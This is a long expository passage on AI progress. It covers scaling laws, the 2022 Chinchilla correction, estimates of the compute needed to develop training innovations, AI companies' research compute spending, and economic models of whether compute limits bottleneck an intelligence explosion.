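Researchers can't try dozens of designs at the size of GPT-3, so they train small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger ones. The formula for this curve is called a scaling law. It describes the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30.

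Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the average loss followed

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which lowers it by about 11 percent. For GPT-3's compute the formula gives a loss of 1.76, equivalent to a probability of about 17 percent for the correct token. A tenth of the compute gives 1.98, or 14 percent. To halve the loss, a company would need 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times as much.

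The small exponent also means that a slightly better design can save a lot of compute. If a change lowers the loss by 1 percent at the same compute, the old design needs 0.99^−20 times as much compute to match it, or 22 percent more. For a 5 percent reduction, it needs 2.8 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a transformer's shape hardly matters, partly because a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But by their own formula, closing a full 3 percent gap would take almost twice the compute.

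A researcher can now test an idea with one ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Such a test would have taken the 2017 machine just under five days. Chance limits what it can detect. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training the same model from different random starting points changes the loss by about 0.02. At a loss of 3, using 14 percent more compute has an equally large effect, so a single comparison could easily miss a smaller improvement. Stockfish's programmers had the same problem detecting two-point improvements and solved it by playing tens of thousands of games.

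### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to decide how to spend a larger budget. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the published figure. With 100 times the compute, their formulas recommend a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much text. Other companies built very large models along similar lines, most of them also trained on about 300 billion tokens.

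This advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute should be split into ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. One of their methods was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of several sizes on each. A model that was too small couldn't learn enough, and one that was too large used up the budget before it had trained on enough text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They found that size for each budget and fitted a line through the results.

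DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights, and the fits implied that a model about a quarter of that size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run. The largest of the nine compute budgets in the small trials was less than 1/190 of Gopher's.

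The earlier mistake came partly from the size of the training steps. Researchers usually shrink these steps during a run, which helps a model settle at a low loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and estimated what a short run would achieve from the loss partway through a long one, when the steps were still large. This made training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of how quickly data should grow. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study, which added to the error because the true curve bends slightly.

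*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was worth as much as multiplying the compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, and by four for one the size of PaLM. A small error in the trials had wasted a lot of compute at full size. Better trials corrected it within about two years, but they took hundreds of runs, which few university laboratories could have paid for.

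Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it is not always best either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies now train small models on far more text than this, because a small model costs less each time somebody uses it.

### GPT-4, and what the curves miss

OpenAI relied on the method for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the team needed methods that behaved predictably at every size. It fitted the formula

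*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant *c* represents the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every next word. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its results, the team predicted the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. The prediction was very accurate.

This formula looks different from the 2020 formula because it includes a constant. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the constant. With the constant, Chinchilla's formula gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the loss that training can still remove, so ten times the compute cuts that part by about 30 percent.

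Loss is only an indirect measure of what people want from a model. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from the results of smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But the team left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. It can't predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model can do, which is what matters most for general intelligence.

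*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. A forecast of the loss is therefore little help in predicting performance on such a task unless somebody already knows the threshold. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise given what the person knew at the time, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

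A scaling law also describes only the design that researchers fitted it to. They can't use it to choose a new design to try, and an idea can do much better on large models than they would expect from small trials. Small trials therefore greatly shorten the search for improvements to a known design, but help much less with finding a different one.

### Which came first, the design or the money

Before it had a good language model, OpenAI decided that it needed enormous machines. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that large clusters were worth having but mattered less. This was close to McCarthy's position in 1976. By early 2017, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the organization had concluded that general AI would take billions of dollars a year. An email to Musk, reprinted in AI Singapore's *OpenAI and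 Elon Musk* (2024), called compute necessary and "possibly even sufficient", because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s.

The evidence for this came from image networks, game-playing programs and OpenAI's own work on the video game Dota. In July 2017 Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing. But he expected that once researchers had the hardware, they would find the right algorithm in two to four years of experiments with competing agents in a simulated world. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. So OpenAI bet on compute while expecting a rather different design from the one it eventually used.

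| Date | Result | Money and machines |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Eight graphics chips |
| July 2017 | | OpenAI plans to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, for up to $12 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | |
| March 2019 | | OpenAI creates a profit-making company to raise billions |
| July 2019 | | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
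| 2025 | | Largest cloud companies issue up to about $150 billion of AI-related bonds |
| 2026 | | They are on course to issue more than $305 billion |

Early funding was small. Musk and other donors gave the nonprofit OpenAI a little over $130 million in total. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since the 2012 image network, but estimated that even these runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars.

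Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was a bet on a partial success. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had shown that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but five months later OpenAI still had no product to sell. In announcing the investment, OpenAI (2019) said that neural networks with growing compute had produced an advance in AI every year since 2012, and that it needed a lot of capital to continue. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws six months after the deal, and GPT-3 followed four months later. GPT-2 probably helped to persuade Microsoft, but OpenAI was already looking for billions. In *OpenAI LP*, the March announcement of its new company, OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale much faster than it had planned when it was founded.

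The sums grew far larger after ChatGPT, a product that ordinary people wanted to use. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 300 times Microsoft's first investment.

The design claim explains most of the spending but not its timing, which depended on the bet on compute. The transformer worked on a small machine, and vast sums followed within about nine years. But GPT-3 showed how much more the design could do, and the people who paid for it did so because they believed in compute, before they had good evidence that it would work. Without them, the transformer might have remained a good translation program for longer, much as LeCun's network remained a good check reader. Scaling laws then made larger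 investments easier to justify, because a company could roughly predict what it would get. Chess programmers had been able to offer computer companies the same predictability.

Companies are again spending ahead of results. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes the Bank's description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Borrowing lets companies build machines before earning the revenue to pay for them. If that revenue falls short, the machines may stop growing for a while even though the design works.

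### Ideas as the bottleneck again

By November 2025 Sutskever had returned to something like his view of 2016. In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what should come after scaling. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't think it would transform everything. He added that training text was running out and that models still generalized far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model that has practiced every available programming problem may reintroduce one bug while fixing another.

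Sutskever agreed that computers in the 1990s were too slow for researchers to demonstrate their good ideas convincingly, but he thought this was no longer true. The 2012 image network used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's chips. He thought companies now have far more compute than they need to test a new idea, and that there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

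The chip counts are persuasive about single experiments but don't show how many experiments were run. Patel also objected that the transformer became famous only because people tested it at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, would recognize the next transformer among 50 ideas without the compute of its larger rivals. Sutskever answered that the company had raised $3 billion, that rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, and that a truly different idea can be proven without the largest machine. He has an obvious interest in that last claim being true. It is plausible for an idea that works as well at a small size as the transformer did, but less so for an ability like GPT-3's, which was weak in small models.

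Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, goes further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gave a 75 percent chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI, meaning one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Signals cross the brain's synapses perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each, for a total of at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks the real requirement could be about 100 times lower, because a program that uses the brain's methods directly needn't imitate its cells. He compares this with software that imitates an old game console. A perfect copy of one console needed a processor running 1,000 times faster than the original, but ordinary computers in the 1990s could run imitations good enough for playing the games.

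If Byrnes is right, we already have an enormous hardware overhang. He is quite confident that AI at von Neumann's level needs important new ideas, and he thinks a startup or university group could find them, since people do far more tinkering on small machines than on the largest ones. But his estimate of the hardware needed assumes that somebody already knows the design and has spent a few years making it efficient. It leaves out the compute needed to find the design and train the system. In chess, running a champion-level program needed far less compute than developing one.

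Events since the interview make it harder to believe that current designs had reached their limit. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. In 2017 Sutskever expected AI to prove a long-standing open theorem within three years. It took longer, but the proof came only a year after he called for a return to research.

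Whether the proof is evidence for compute or for new ideas depends on how Anthropic built the model, and the leading companies publish little about how they build theirs. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, because of competition and safety. Some of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which changed the training procedure and also uses a great deal of compute. Mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and score each attempt. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence about how far existing methods can go with enough compute and checkable answers than about whether models can learn a new job from a few hours of practice, the ability Sutskever said was missing.

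## What it took to find 36 improvements in language-model training

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, estimates how much compute it takes to develop an improvement in language-model training. It uses reports from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which have published far more about how they build their models than OpenAI did for GPT-4. Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

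For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. Barnett also estimated the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second.

### From six days on one machine to more than GPT-3

The experiments in the transformer paper total 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than twice what the large translation model took alone. The group's eight-chip machine could run them all in about six days.

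| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Connects words by attention alone | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides what a training run must store among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Calculates attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
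| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size and amount of text | 1.05 × 10²³ | not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | not known |

Developing multi-token prediction took almost 10,000 times as much compute as developing the transformer, and more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. ZeRO needed almost no compute because it changes only how the chips share the work. The result is mathematically the same, so a few training steps are enough to test it, but those steps have to run on a large machine. The machine used for ZeRO was as fast as 50 of Nvidia's later H100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute, most of them for similar reasons.

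Among the other 27, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware speed slightly more than doubled each year. But each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so by these figures researchers' spending per innovation nearly doubled annually.

This could mean that researchers had used up the ideas that work on small machines, or that they ran bigger tests because they had bigger machines, as the Toronto team did with its graphics cards in 2012. Barnett found that innovations developed on faster hardware also tended to use more compute, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

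### Half of them under a cap

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed if a government had limited their compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half with only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

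The two halves overlap only partly, however, and only about a dozen of the 36 innovations clearly fit under both limits. A limit of eight H100s excludes ZeRO and most other methods for dividing training among many chips, while a limit on total compute excludes multi-token prediction and the Chinchilla experiments. Barnett also found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. Of the other 13, nine used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation, but it would take almost three months at their full rated speed, and multi-token prediction would take a year and a half.

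The date of an innovation matters even more. Nine of the 11 innovations from before 2021 used no more compute than GPT-2, but seven of the eight from 2024 used over 30 times as much. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed most of the early innovations but hardly any of the recent ones in their original form. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near that level might slow progress.

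Researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it. Under a compute cap, they would probably have tested smaller models and stopped unpromising runs earlier, and they might have looked for different ideas. So the estimates can't show the minimum compute needed to make these discoveries.

### The tests that nobody published

The estimates also leave out failures, such as variants that the transformer's developers tried but didn't report. If researchers try ten ideas of similar size for each one they publish, the real search takes ten times the compute in Barnett's table. Barnett calls the figures a lower bound and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they used on unpublished experiments. The table also includes only each paper's own experiments, although most innovations build on earlier work, and it can't include anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic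 kept secret.

Papers that introduce a method also tend to overstate its gains. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who later retested several of these methods, found that such papers reported much larger gains than papers that used the methods only for comparison.

A first paper is often not enough to convince a company to use an idea in an expensive training run. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI published a way to train models to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. Their work used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek used even more, 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, to check the method for its own models. This is one of the few second tests included in the table.

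Such checks are necessary because small trials can overstate or understate how well an idea will work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It also suggests that training on human feedback, or training a model to reason before it answers, would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Both methods later became very important. People could have thought of them while using small machines, but they needed large ones to find out that the methods worked.

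### Looking for a gain of 22,000

In a list of innovations, a small adjustment and the transformer each count as one. Researchers usually compare the value of innovations by how much compute each one saves. If the old design needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 100, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2024, applied this measure to over 200 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, falling to about a third each year. At that rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. The compute actually used for training grew about a millionfold in the same period. The paper warned that no comparison in its data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some innovations might help only at certain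 sizes.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where such a large gain could have come from. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern part | Compute-equivalent gain |
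|---|---|
| Scaling signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, instead of a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer way to calculate a unit's output | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together can overstate their combined effect. The team built a "retro" transformer with four older parts, similar to the 2017 design. The separate tests implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car isn't designed for it. An ablation can therefore exaggerate how much a part contributed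 to progress, since researchers adjusted the rest of the design to work with it.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were the usual kind of recurrent network before the transformer. Even the whole change from LSTMs to modern transformers gave a gain of only 7.9 in these small tests.

### A gain that grows with the budget

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights for the transformer, and fitted a scaling law to each. The loss was

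*L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^−*α*

where *C* is the training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The LSTM had *A* = 39.7 and *α* = 0.067, and the retro transformer had *A* = 74.9 and *α* = 0.089. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. If the two networks reach the same loss with compute *C*ₗ for the LSTM and *C*ₜ for the transformer, then

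39.7 × *C*ₗ^−0.067 = 74.9 × *C*ₜ^−0.089

and solving for the gain gives

*C*ₗ / *C*ₜ ≈ 0.000077 × *C*ₜ^0.328

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 3.3 × 10¹⁸ (the base model of 2017) | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 90 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Only the first row is close to the budgets the team tested. The second row has some independent support. An earlier study of English-to-French translation found that a transformer from 2017 needed 61 times less compute than a network from 2014. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to the compute in the last row.

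The 2022 correction, which rebalanced model size and data, also becomes more valuable with scale. The team calculated the gain from the Chinchilla formula instead of running new experiments, and got a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

Extended to the budgets of 2023, all the changes together improve efficiency by a factor of 3,360 over an LSTM. The move to transformers and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because gains multiply. These two changes improved efficiency by a factor of about 1,270, and everything else by less than 3. The total is still well short of the earlier estimate of 22,000. The remaining difference may come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations that the team didn't test, or that estimate may be too high.

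The total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference a quarter smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The same two changes provided most of the gain in every version. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has done the same for LSTMs.

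### Progress without a new idea

If these curves are roughly right, part of the progress credited to better design comes from bigger machines. The compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 60 percent a year even if nobody invents anything. In that case, a researcher would find rapid progress in algorithms by comparing each year's best model with an LSTM, but none by comparing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

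Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, separates the two effects using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms gained a factor of 21,400 at the compute leading companies used. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have gained a factor of 155, about half as much on a logarithmic scale. Almost all of that smaller gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

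The true share may be larger. The MIT team treated mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network process each token, as a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain instead grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

The gain comes from the design and the machines together, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. An LSTM would have gained far less from the same machines, just as the old chess program Rebel 6 still lost almost every game after getting 200 times as much compute.

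### What newer measurements found

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Ten times the training compute would raise a model's score from 50 to about 69 percent. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold in about a year and a half. But the compute behind the best models grew almost 5,000-fold and explains 80 to 90 percent of their performance.

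Algorithms mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the same test fell by a factor of 50. Even within one company, some models used compute over 40 times as efficiently as others. But Mertens and colleagues assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. If some improvements save more on large models, the method may count part of their value as an effect of compute.

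In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported experiments that separate the effect of the training text from that of the rest of the design. The experiments combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of about 44, but the newest methods and text together achieved only about 15. As in the MIT ablations, the combined gain seems to be smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

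These experiments were also small. Careful text selection may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from worse text. Better methods probably matter more at large sizes, because many of them prevent long runs on thousands of chips from failing, a benefit that small tests can't show.

| Source | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Over 200 models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 |
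| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the compute of 2023 | about 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Many models' benchmark scores | 6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments on methods and text, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 |
| Epoch AI | A guess that includes later stages of training | 10 |

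*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes in its estimate that gains don't depend on scale, and leaves a test of this for future work. Epoch AI's essay, by the 2024 study's lead author, accepts a serious criticism of that study, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast. The essay still estimates tenfold growth a year, with a range of 2 to 50, partly because several approaches suggest rapid progress. It considers the transformer's growing gain plausible but calls the extrapolation from such small experiments heroic.

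*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still describes these estimates as differing by an order of magnitude. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable if the answer depends on model size and on which old design is chosen for comparison.

### Ideas that only a large machine can show

If an idea's advantage grows with compute, the idea is easier to notice on a larger machine. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly built transformer might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, but its inventor could still hardly miss the difference. On a small machine, a slightly wrong setting could easily hide the whole advantage.

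Extrapolated to 10¹³ FLOP, well below the range used for the fit, the curves give the transformer a gain of only about 1.4 over the LSTM. A typical 1990s workstation would have needed about 12 days for a test of that size. A researcher who had thought of the transformer then might have seen little or no improvement over the LSTM and reasonably given up the idea. ReLU would have had the same problem on the digit reader of 1989.

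This strengthens the turnaround claim, which is usually about how many tests a researcher can run. A faster machine also allows larger tests, and some good ideas show a benefit only in those. But SwiGLU and most of the other small changes the MIT team tested seem to save about the same share of compute at any size, so a patient researcher could have found them on a modest machine.

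## How AI companies spend compute on experiments, and what more of it would buy

AI companies keep most of their experiments secret, but their accounts give some idea of how much compute they use for research. The final training run seems to take up only a small part of that compute.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it estimated that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of about $5 billion for research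 and development (R&D).

Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that it had trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and almost $1.2 billion, with about $400 million near the middle. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute.

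OpenAI spent the other $4.5 billion or so on experiments, models it never released, artificial training data and other research. These totals are approximate because the investor documents contained projections for the last months of 2024. But final runs would make up half of the spending only if their true share were five times the estimated tenth. Barnett's catalog of 36 innovations could count only the experiments that papers reported, and these figures suggest that it may have missed a lot of experimentation.

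### Other companies and later years

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used them to repeat the estimate. For most models they started from the amount of calculation and converted it to money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

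For example, training a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours if each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the program reaches a quarter of that peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the training costs a little over $2 million.

Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, as jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests.

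Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the leaders to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

Epoch AI has also compared R&D with the cost of serving users. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and its figures for the Chinese companies come from their accounts. The table adds OpenAI's figures for 2024.

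| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The R&D share of OpenAI's compute fell to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research didn't shrink, because OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Epoch AI also reported a projected rise in OpenAI's R&D compute spending from $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025.

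Anthropic has grown even faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. R&D still gets the larger share. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) found that less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A company that could easily manage with less experiment compute would have a strong reason to cut a bill that large.

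### What happened when chips became free

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a "gating factor" for the company's research and says it may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Researchers were using AI coding agents much more, but OpenAI also had far more compute, so the data don't show which of the two caused the increase.

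On August 7 OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, a new model that showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to similar work on other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. So researchers had other runs ready for most of the freed chips within days, and many more of the chips would have stood idle if they had been short of things to try.

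This is still weak evidence about the value of those runs, because a researcher with free chips may well start a test that isn't worth much. It is also compatible with Sutskever's view that companies have far more compute than they need to test a new idea, since each test can take little compute even when many are waiting to run.

### A formula for labor and compute

Economists have a standard way to describe how much a company gains from more of one input when the other stays fixed. In AI research the inputs are labor *L* and compute *K*, and the output *Y* is the pace at which methods improve. If all three are measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1, the formula is

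*Y* = [*aL*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*K*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

The weight on labor is *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, and *r* measures how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company minimizing its costs will use about 2 percent more compute per worker.

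Amdahl's law is the case in which *r* is −1 and the elasticity is 0.5. The formula then becomes 1 / (*a*/*L* + (1 − *a*)/*K*). With *a* = 1/3, a thinker ten times faster gives a gain of 1.43, the same as in the 15-day design cycle. When *r* is closer to zero, researchers can change the work, for instance by thinking longer so they can run fewer tests. At *r* = 0 the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and more labor always helps.

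For any negative *r*, fixed compute caps the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through *r* = −0.2 and *a* = 0.5. With 100,000 times today's labor, *L*^−0.2 is 0.1, so the bracket comes to 0.05 + 0.5 and the pace to 0.55^−5, or about 20 times today's. With unlimited labor, the first term disappears and leaves 0.5^−5, so a company using the same machines can't exceed 32 times today's pace.

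The ceiling moves a great deal with small changes in *r*:

| *r* | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

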